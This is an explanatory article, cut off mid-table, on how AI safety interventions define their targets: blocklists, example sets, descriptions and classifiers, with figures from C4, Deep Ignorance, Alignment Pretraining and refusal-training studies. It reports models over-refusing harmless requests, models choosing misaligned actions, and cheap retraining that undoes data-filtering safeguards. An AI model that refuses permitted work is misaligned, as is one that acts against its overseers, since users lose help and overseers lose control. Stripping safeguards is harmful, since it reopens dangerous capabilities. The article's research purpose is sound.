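# How safety interventions specify what to target, from word lists to learned classifiers

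## What does it mean to specify the target of a safety intervention?

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of what it learns is unwelcome. Developers therefore add safety interventions, which make the model refuse certain requests, deprive it of certain knowledge or stop certain text from reaching anyone. The intended target of an intervention is the content, knowledge or behaviour that the developers want it to act on, such as instructions for building a weapon or fraudulent messages.

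A program can't act on an intention, so someone has to give it a concrete stand-in, called the target specification. This can be a list of words, a set of sample texts, a page of rules or a trained classifier. Where the specification differs from the intended target, the intervention does the wrong thing even though it works as built. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a model's training data as a safe test of how to remove dangerous material, and they concede that their classifier had this problem. They trained it to find text that contains medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and a passage can do one without the other.

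### Four interventions

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the standard recipe trains the model to imitate a mix of ordinary requests with answers and harmful requests with safe refusals, and the refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the mix. Whoever chooses which requests get a refusal has to define the target.

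Unlearning tries to remove something a model has already learned. Developers define the target by choosing a forget set of examples the model should lose, along with a retain set on which its behaviour should stay the same. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals that are both called unlearning. One is to undo the effect of particular training texts, as when a person demands the deletion of their data. The other, which safety work usually needs, is to remove the whole concept or behaviour that the texts exemplify, and they note that a partial set of examples is not enough to specify that behaviour. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between the real forget set, which holds passages found word for word in the training data, and the ideal one, which adds every other text carrying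 the same information.

Content filtering removes or blocks text. A filter can act on training data before the model learns from it, on a user's prompt before the model answers, or on the model's output before the user sees it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a data filter as a function that scores each text and a rule that keeps or drops the text based on its score. Filters on prompts and outputs often have the same two parts. The definition of what to filter must be ready before the first text arrives, and the filter applies it to each text separately.

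Steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the simplest version, h′ = h + α·v, which adds a steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h at some layer. The vector often comes from subtracting activations on examples without a behaviour from activations on examples with it, so computing it requires defining the behaviour. A second definition may specify when to add the vector. Lee and colleagues point out that without one, a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

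### Four kinds of specification

An *enumeration* specifies a target by listing terms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied a blocklist to training data, and in one version, documents containing two or more blocked terms went on to a classifier. Lists can also shape refusals. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) included refusal statements in training replies only when a harmful query contained one chosen word, such as "kill". The resulting models complied less often with harmless queries containing that word.

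*Examples* define the target by showing instances of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses sets of harmful and benign requests. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) uses two sets of texts, scrambling a model's internal representations of the forget set while preserving those of the retain set. In steering, the refusal vector in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) is the difference between average activations on two sets of examples.

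A *description* states in ordinary language what belongs to the target. *Llama Guard* (2023) uses a separate model to label prompts and responses, and this model's prompt includes a list of disallowed categories. The "taxonomies" in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describe good and bad replies to users in distress, and OpenAI used them to help train ChatGPT. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses prompts to generate textbook-style forget sets instead of using texts picked by experts.

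A *learned detector* is a trained classifier that gives each item a score. Its input may be the text itself, or it may be a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Lee and colleagues use a method similar to a probe. They add the refusal vector only if the similarity between the activations on a prompt and a second vector exceeds a set threshold.

The last two kinds, descriptions and detectors, often rest on examples. A description has no effect until a person or a model applies it to cases, and developers frequently turn it into training data first. For instance, some of the clinicians who worked with OpenAI wrote ideal responses. A detector learns from labelled cases. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) started from a written definition of medical text that includes symptoms and human anatomy but excludes psychiatry and public health. A language model with that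 definition in its instructions labelled 50,000 web documents, and a small classifier learned from the labels. The classifier therefore inherits both the choices in the definition and the labelling model's mistakes.

Still, a separate detector has a large practical advantage over training a model directly on examples. Its developers can run it on labelled texts that weren't used to build it, count the errors and adjust it before it blocks or deletes anything. Refusal training produces no separate part to check in this way. The boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers is somewhere in the weights, and developers can find it only by prompting the finished model.

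A target specified only by harmful examples can end up including harmless requests. In one comparison, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained six models on only harmful requests and refusals, one category of harm at a time. The models refused 93% to 100% of harmful test prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones, because nothing in the training data marked where refusing should stop. Refusal sets therefore need a harmless half, ideally with boundary examples, which are harmless items that closely resemble the target.

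### Misses, spillover and thresholds

A *miss* is something within the intended target that the specification fails to catch. *Spillover* is harmless material that it catches, usually called over-refusal in refusal training. Misses that share a cause form a *coverage gap*. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial text-safety service, found such a gap. The service flagged 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators of fraud or abuse but only 63.6% of third-party reports that such harm was under way, at least when the tester left the service's optional settings for such reports unset.

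Three ratios turn these errors into numbers:

- recall = target items caught ÷ all target items
- precision = target items caught ÷ all items caught
- false-positive rate = harmless items caught ÷ all harmless items

Each miss lowers recall, while each case of spillover lowers precision and raises the false-positive rate. Recall is the hardest of the three to measure because it is a share of the whole target, and nobody has a complete collection of that. Researchers have to use a labelled sample instead. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers designed a blocklist to reach 100% recall on 230 documents they had labelled. Because they fitted the list to those documents, the result is weak evidence of its recall on others.

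With a detector, developers also choose a *threshold*, the score above which an item counts as caught. Lowering it catches more of the target but also more harmless material. Glarou and Jaggi used two thresholds on one classifier. They set a high one to select documents to train the model against, because any harmless document in that set would damage knowledge they meant to keep. At that threshold, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.51. They set a low one to remove medical documents from the training data. That filter caught 99% of them, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. The detector in *CT0* (2026) screens requests to a cybersecurity model. Lowering its threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 0.889 to 0.955 and the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%.

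### Six sentences about viruses

Rathi and Radford note that the word "virus" can concern virology or computer security, depending entirely on context. Suppose a developer wants to exclude research-level virology from a model's training data but keep school biology and everything about computers. The outcomes below are invented, but each is an error that its kind of specification can easily produce.

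| Sentence | In the target? | List: "virus" | Examples | Description | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A virus wiped the files on my laptop. | no | caught | passed | passed | 0.15 |
| 2. Our class learned that a virus is smaller than a bacterium. | no | caught | caught | passed | 0.65 |
| 3. The team compared the virus's genome with older samples. | yes | caught | caught | caught | 0.95 |
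| 4. The capsid assembles from repeating protein units. | yes | passed | passed | caught | 0.80 |
| 5. Influenza strains differ in two surface proteins. | yes | passed | caught | passed | 0.55 |
| 6. Bread dough rises faster in a warm kitchen. | no | passed | passed | passed | 0.01 |

The list wrongly flags the laptop and classroom sentences and misses two of the three virology sentences, so its precision and recall are both one third. Adding "capsid" and "influenza" would catch the two missed sentences in this table, but the list would still flag the laptop and classroom sentences.

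Suppose we specify the target with examples, using sample texts on viral genomes and influenza as the target and texts on computing and cookery as the harmless half. This method misses sentence 4 because no sample covered virus structure. It wrongly flags the school lesson because the harmless half included nothing like it. Precision and recall are both two thirds.

The description is "research on viruses that infect living things, but not school teaching". Someone applying it could reasonably read sentence 5 as textbook material and let it pass, which would make precision perfect and recall two thirds.

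At a threshold of 0.7, the detector does as well as the description. At 0.5, it catches all three target sentences but also wrongly flags the school lesson, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75. No threshold classifies all six sentences correctly, because the school lesson scores higher than the target sentence on influenza.

### When the target is rare

Half of those six sentences belong to the target. In real use the share, or *prevalence*, is usually far smaller, and precision depends on it heavily. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence p:

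precision = r·p ÷ (r·p + f·(1 − p))

A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate screens 10,000 prompts. At 30% prevalence, 3,000 prompts are harmful. The filter catches 2,700 of them and wrongly flags 350 of the 7,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 89%. At 1% prevalence, the same filter catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 495 of 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision drops to 15% because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by much more.

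The share of harmful items varies widely between test sets, and a detector's precision depends on that share. *Granite Guardian* (2024) counts 522 harmful prompts among the 1,680 in the OpenAI Moderation test set, a common benchmark for guard models, or 31%. ToxicChat, which consists of real user queries to a chatbot, has 362 harmful items and 2,491 benign ones in the version listed in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), so about 13% are harmful. The test set for the *CT0* detector has 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, so about 90% are harmful. On that set, when a second model checked the detector's uncertain cases, the pair reached a precision of 98.4% with a false-positive rate of 14.8%. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

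Some targets are much rarer than 1%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred of the example filter's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 harmless messages. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

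A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence in the test. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) calls for reporting the two together in tests of defences against deepfake fraud. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better from a test to real use, but they also depend on the mix of material. In Tuzhykov's study, the service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by a small edit, and none of 99 messages on unrelated subjects. A test with many borderline examples can thus make a filter look worse than it would be on everyday traffic.

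### Which intervention uses which specification

The table gives one system for each pairing, or a dash where it has no example. Some pairings merge in practice. For example, a filter that starts from examples generally becomes a learned detector once someone trains a classifier on them. Glarou and Jaggi's method is in the unlearning row because it applies an unlearning-style update, though during the model's initial training rather than afterwards.

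| | Enumeration | Examples | Description | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training** | Single-word refusal experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* | Harmful and benign request sets in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* | Taxonomies that OpenAI used in training ChatGPT | – |
| **Unlearning** | – | RMU with medical texts as the forget set, as run by Rathi and Radford | Generated textbook-style forget sets in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* | Medical-document classifier of Glarou and Jaggi |
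| **Content filtering** | Training-data blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* | – | Guard model in *Llama Guard* | Classifier of single words and word parts by Rathi and Radford |
| **Steering** | – | Refusal vector in *What Drives Representation Steering?* | – | Conditional refusal vector of Lee and colleagues |

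## What happens when the target is a list of words?

The simplest way to specify a target is a blocklist, a list of strings that a program looks for in each text. Because the program matches strings without considering their meaning, it runs fast, and anyone with the list can predict what it will flag. It also therefore flags harmless texts that contain a listed term and misses target texts that contain none.

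### Building and applying a blocklist

Some developers write their terms by hand. Others extract them from documents, either by ranking words statistically or by asking a language model to pick out the distinctive ones. Many lists combine these methods. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for educational chatbots, scored candidate keywords for risk and tested cut-offs between the top 1% and the top 20%. The top 5% gave the best balance of precision and recall. Experts then edited the list, and the final version had 350 terms. They removed or down-weighted high-scoring phrases such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes" because students use them in legitimate questions, such as how free speech differs from hate speech.

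The developers also need a matching rule. A program that looks for listed strings inside longer words finds unlisted compounds, but it also flags the name of the English town Scunthorpe, which contains an obscenity. Matching whole words avoids this but misses plurals, misspellings and synonyms that aren't on the list. According to NYU's *Banned*, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot contained a list of 1,170 words stored as hashes, which are codes computed from each word. Words that differ by a single letter have unrelated hashes, so a list in this form can catch only exact matches. The researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

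The next choice is how many matches to require before flagging a text, which matters most for long texts. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of harmless text is on the list by accident, and that matches occur independently. A 400-word page then has a 4% chance of containing at least one match, and a 10,000-word report has a 63% chance. Requiring two matches reduces these chances to 0.08% and 26%, but it also misses any target text with only one match.

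Once a list flags a text, developers can delete the sentence or the whole document, withhold a model's reply, or send the text to a second, more careful check. Some researchers use lists only for measurement, for example by counting a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock apology.

### C4: a list made for search suggestions

The best-known blocklist in language-model training comes from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company that compiled it to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company gives its test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the contents subjective and notes that the answer varies between cultures. An overly broad list does little harm in search suggestions, because the user loses only one suggestion when a word is wrongly blocked.

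The makers of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, used the same list to filter text for training models such as Google's T5. They started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They intended to target offensive language, including hateful, obscene and sexual text, and they deleted every page that contained even one listed word.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The version without it has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), while C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect when a single match removes a page, because longer pages have more chances to contain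 a match.

To see what the removed pages were about, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the other 69% may still have been harmful, since hateful text was also a target, but much of what the list removed was not what its authors at Shutterstock had in mind.

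Dodge and colleagues also measured how strongly 22 patterns for identity terms were associated with removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", had a stronger association than racial and ethnic terms. These scores rank the terms but don't give a removal rate for each. They then read a random sample of 50 removed documents containing "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most removals in this small sample were correct, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary text about gay people.

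For dialects, the study does give removal rates. A statistical model, based on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data, assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled:

| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

A model that learned from tweets may misjudge web pages, and the removal rates don't separate harmless documents from offensive ones. Part of the difference may still come from the list itself, because how offensive a word is depends on who uses it. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur that is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. The filter also removed text in varieties of English that were already rare. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents and Hispanic-aligned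 English 0.09%. The list also missed some hateful text, since people can write it without using a listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training sets from the web.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied the C4 word list to web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people would disappear if a filter deleted every sentence with a listed word. This filter removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from post-colonial countries and minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Three classifiers built to detect toxic text each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Some of the gap between women and men may reflect actual sexual content, because "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among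 Western women.

The same study tested a second list, derived from HateBase, a collection of hate-speech vocabulary. Its most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", while the Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words. Developers could reasonably call either list a filter for harmful text, but the two lists would remove different text.

### Deep Ignorance: a list extracted from scientific papers

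The C4 list had little connection to the target that C4's makers gave it. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers instead derived their list from examples of the target. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The benchmark comes with a collection of related scientific papers, and the researchers turned these into a blocklist in four steps:

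1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, read 15,231 of the papers and extracted scientific keywords unlikely to appear in general text.
2. The same model checked each keyword on its own and confirmed whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, with general biology papers accounting for the rest. They chose 40% after trying several values on a validation set.
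4. They flagged any document that contained at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms.

The 40% rule is lenient, since a term could pass even if most of its occurrences were in ordinary biology papers. A random sample of 100 terms from the final list includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). It also includes a standard liquid for growing cells and a commercial kit for extracting DNA. Such terms appear in dangerous research because they are common in laboratory research generally.

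The rule also can't detect terms that are specialised within biology but common elsewhere, because it compares target papers only with other biology papers. For example, "coronaviruses" may be a good sign of virology among scientific papers, but on the web it can also appear in articles about travel, schools or the stock market.

The researchers tested the list on two labelled sets:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
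|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, plus versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

Both recall figures are less informative than they look. In the first set, the targets are held-out papers from the collection that supplied the terms, and rewritten versions of those papers. The second set adds roughly 7,700 web documents from a pool that the list had already flagged, so the list automatically catches every added target, and recall rises slightly as a result. Neither test could include a web document about dangerous biology that used none of the listed terms.

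The precision figures come from sets where more than a third of the documents are targets. Combined with the makeup of the first set, they imply that the list flagged about 53% of that set's harmless documents. Many of those were biology papers, which are much harder to tell apart from the target than typical web pages are.

### Precision on web text

In the actual pretraining data, the list flagged 8.42% of documents. To estimate how many of these were targets, assume that 1% of all documents belong to the target and that recall is 98%, as in the tests. The precision would then be:

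precision = 0.98 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0842 ≈ 0.116, or about 12%

For 10,000 documents, this gives:

| | Target | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 744 | 842 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,156 | 9,158 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 1% is an assumption, and precision depends on it. If 0.5% of documents were targets, precision would be about 6%, and at 2% it would be about 23%.

The researchers didn't measure precision or recall on the real training data, but their labels allow a rough check of precision. Llama labeled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it assigned about 8,500 of them, or 11%, to the target. This is close to the estimate of 12%, although Llama's labels may contain errors. The full pretraining set had about 410 million documents, and at 12% precision, the list removed about 30 million harmless ones.

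### Adding a classifier

A second filter can reduce this spillover by reviewing what the list flags. The researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to separate target documents from harmless ones. It scored the parts of each flagged document, and they removed the document if any part scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold this low, they kept a flagged document only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless.

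The list makes this review practical because checking for strings takes little computation and cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents without further review. Even when the researchers used both stages throughout training, building and running the filters took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The drawback is that a second stage can't recover what the first one missed. A target document is removed only if both stages catch it, so their recalls multiply:

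overall recall = recall of the list × recall of the classifier on targets that the list flagged

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the targets that the list flags. Overall recall is then 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, so the list and classifier together would remove 93 of the 100 targets in the table above. If the classifier also cleared 90% of the 744 harmless documents that the list flagged, only 74 would remain flagged, and precision would rise from 12% to 56%. But if the list's recall on web text were only 80%, overall recall could not exceed 80%, even with a perfect classifier.

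The researchers tested how these choices affect a model by training 6.9-billion-parameter versions on 550 billion tokens each. Most of this was pretraining on web text. The last 50 billion tokens made up an "annealing" phase with more scientific and instructional material. The proxy score below is the average of two tests based on WMDP-Bio, and lower is better. The general knowledge score is the average of four standard benchmarks.

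| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Biothreat-proxy score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| List | List | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| List | List and classifier | 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | under 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
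| List and classifier | List | under 8.42% | 9.36% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the proxy tests, so every filter removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. The four filtered models scored within about one point of each other on these tests. Adding the classifier to the annealing phase nearly halved the share of documents removed there, while the proxy score rose by half a point.

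The proxy tests needed care because a model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. For the second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

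The general-knowledge column gives weaker grounds for preferring one filter to another. Most of the variation comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores range from 47% to 54%. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, each filtered model scores within one point of the unfiltered model. Each row represents a single model, so chance could explain differences of this size.

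Filtering with the list did little damage even though its precision was only about 12%, partly because web text is plentiful. The researchers trained each filtered model on as many tokens as the unfiltered one by repeating a little of the remaining text. The damage may also look small because the benchmarks don't test what was lost. When the dangerous part of a document is short, deleting the whole document also removes a lot of harmless text, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead.

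The researchers' examination of some removed documents showed that the classifier had clearly not solved the problem. Documents that both stages flagged included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Another was a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of them about drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that translation tasks confused the classifier because it had learned only from English text. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

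### Can retraining undo the filter?

Developers are interested in filtering training data partly because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which often quickly removes safeguards added after the original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted further training on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on Wikipedia text left their proxy scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

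The strength of this protection depends on what an attacker lacks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing time for one such retraining run would cost only about $50. *Deep Ignorance* argues that suitable text would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require more expertise.

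Recovery can also be much faster. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text with a classifier instead of a list. Their largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model against medical text, it needed 2.09 million. The two studies measure different things, and a model probably needs less training to predict typical medical prose than to answer difficult questions on specific facts. Durability figures therefore depend heavily on how recovery is tested.

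Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When *Deep Ignorance* gave its filtered models a passage containing the answer, they performed well on biothreat questions. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

How well filtering works also depends on the type of target. Other teams had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests an explanation. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. If this explanation is right,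 even a list with perfect recall would work better against knowledge than against behaviour.

### Alignment Pretraining: a hand-made list

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models behave worse after reading about badly behaved AI. This required a training set with almost no such text, so the target was discussion of AI systems, especially ones that turn against humans. People discuss this subject in many ways, and the researchers were willing to lose harmless documents to remove nearly all of it.

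The researchers wrote the list by hand and checked it against 529 documents they had labelled, 230 of which depicted AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. The rest included neutral writing about AI, a few positive accounts and unrelated texts. The researchers aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in the next training phase.

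The list has 685 terms. Any one of 221 terms is enough to flag a document. These include the names of AI companies, AI safety organisations and fictional machines such as HAL 9000, as well as technical terms such as "RLHF", a training method based on human feedback. The other terms fall into two groups, and a document that contains a term from each group is also flagged. The first group has 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and the second has words such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

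Unlike the two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance*, this rule requires terms of two different kinds, so it comes closer to describing an idea, namely a machine doing something bad. But the program searches the whole document without checking whether the two words are related. A long article could match because it mentions a robot vacuum cleaner at the start and a dangerous road at the end.

The list flagged a broad range of documents, many of them about science, software, ecology, the military or government. "Agents" with "risk" was among the 20 most frequent triggers, but the two words can also appear together in a text about chemical agents or insurance. "Transformer" was on the list as a type of neural network, but it is also a piece of electrical equipment. One removed document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course, though near the end a guest remarked that humans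 would always be in conflict with another equally intelligent species.

This imprecision was acceptable for the experiment. Each test question offered the models an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. On questions from a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. The list also removed a lot of neutral text about AI and some text on other subjects, so the comparison can't show that stories about bad AI alone caused the difference.

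Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data worked better than removing text, and lowered the rate on the article questions to 9%. The researchers consider their list unsuitable for training models for actual use and suggest more precise filters instead.

### Lists of organisms

A list can also name things other than words. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that RefinedWeb, a training set for the Falcon language models, excludes pages from websites on a list. Developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, use lists of organisms. Public databases label many of these sequences with the organism they come from, so developers can exclude a group of viruses by its label and avoid the ambiguity of the word "virus".

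Maiwald and colleagues describe two examples. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. This exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

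To measure such effects more systematically, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They used four exclusion lists, each containing everything in the one before:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus closely similar proteins from other organisms

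The last list doesn't rely on labels alone, because a model could learn about viruses from non-viral proteins whose sequences closely resemble viral ones.

The exclusions reduced performance on viral proteins with very little effect on other proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking. From the smallest to the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when the data excluded all viruses. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The models apparently learned little about other proteins from viral ones.

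However, the effect varied across viruses. For the largest model, most of the loss on the mutation test came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Their average score fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviral sequences, so their scores had the most room to fall there. Removing all data on a group doesn't guarantee a large loss of ability on that group.

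Longer lists had larger effects, but with diminishing returns. The longest list removed 4.8% of the training entries, about 42 times as many as the shortest, but in the 650-million-parameter model it raised the error in predicting viral sequences by only 1.6 times as much. When a list covered only some viruses, predictions worsened mainly for the families on it. A developer can therefore target particular families quite precisely, but the model can still learn a dangerous family left off the list about as easily as before.

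Further training on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost grew with model size but stayed below $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Further training on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins also recovered part of the loss on the mutation test. The largest filtered model closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

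The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and list, and they measured performance on viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm. Their cost estimate also leaves out the work of finding the excluded sequences. This matters little for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public. Text on dangerous biology may be harder to collect, so the low cost of recovery doesn't carry over directly to language models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard on its own, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the excluded data.

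## What does a model learn to refuse from example requests?

Refusal training gives a model examples to imitate, in which harmful requests are refused and harmless ones are answered. Unlike a blocklist, which catches exactly what matches its entries, the examples don't specify a rule for other requests. The model has to extrapolate to requests it has never seen, and it may draw the line between harmful and harmless requests far from where the developers wanted it.

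### Two sets of examples and a weight

Training minimises a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the target replies a high probability. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* uses a common form of this loss, with one term for each half of the data:

loss = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the harmless examples have no effect. At α = 0.2, each harmless example counts four times as much as each harmful one.

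The harmless half of the examples affects what a model learns to refuse as much as the harmful half does. Suppose the harmful half includes a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. A model could fit this example by refusing to help with theft, by refusing anything about filing cabinets, or by refusing every request. All three rules produce the right reply, so the example can't distinguish between them. A request for a bread recipe in the harmless half counts against refusing everything, but not against refusing anything about filing cabinets. To rule that out too, the developers need a harmless request about filing cabinets. Unlearning similarly uses a forget set and a retain set.

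### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested what models learn from the harmless parts of harmful requests. GPT-4o listed the harmless elements of each harmful training request, then rewrote the request to keep those elements without the harm. If GPT-4o declined to answer its own rewrite, the process was repeated. The paper calls the result a *refusal trigger*, meaning harmless wording that a model has come to associate with refusal. In the filing-cabinet case, the trigger is a question about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely.

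GPT-4o also reworded each trigger in three ways, moving further from the original each time. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet trigger is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with few built-in refusals declined these harmless requests before and after refusal training.

| Harmless request | Before training | After, α = 1 | After, α = 0.2 |
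|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, all elements kept | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Without harmless examples, the model refused nearly everything here, so the α = 0.2 column is more informative. There, the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful training requests, but it still refused almost half of the loosest versions.

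Llama 2 showed a similar decline at α = 0.2, from 67% to 32%, under a different training method. This is weaker evidence because Llama 2 already refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the loosest versions before this training. The researchers also compared Llama 2's activations on everyday queries with its activations on the triggers. Activations on the queries it refused were closer to the trigger activations than those on the queries it answered were, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

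### Matched harmless examples

If triggers cause over-refusal, then training the model to answer them should reduce it. The researchers compared two versions of the harmless half. One had about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the other had only 248 examples built from the triggers. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Test | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
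|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Everyday queries (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
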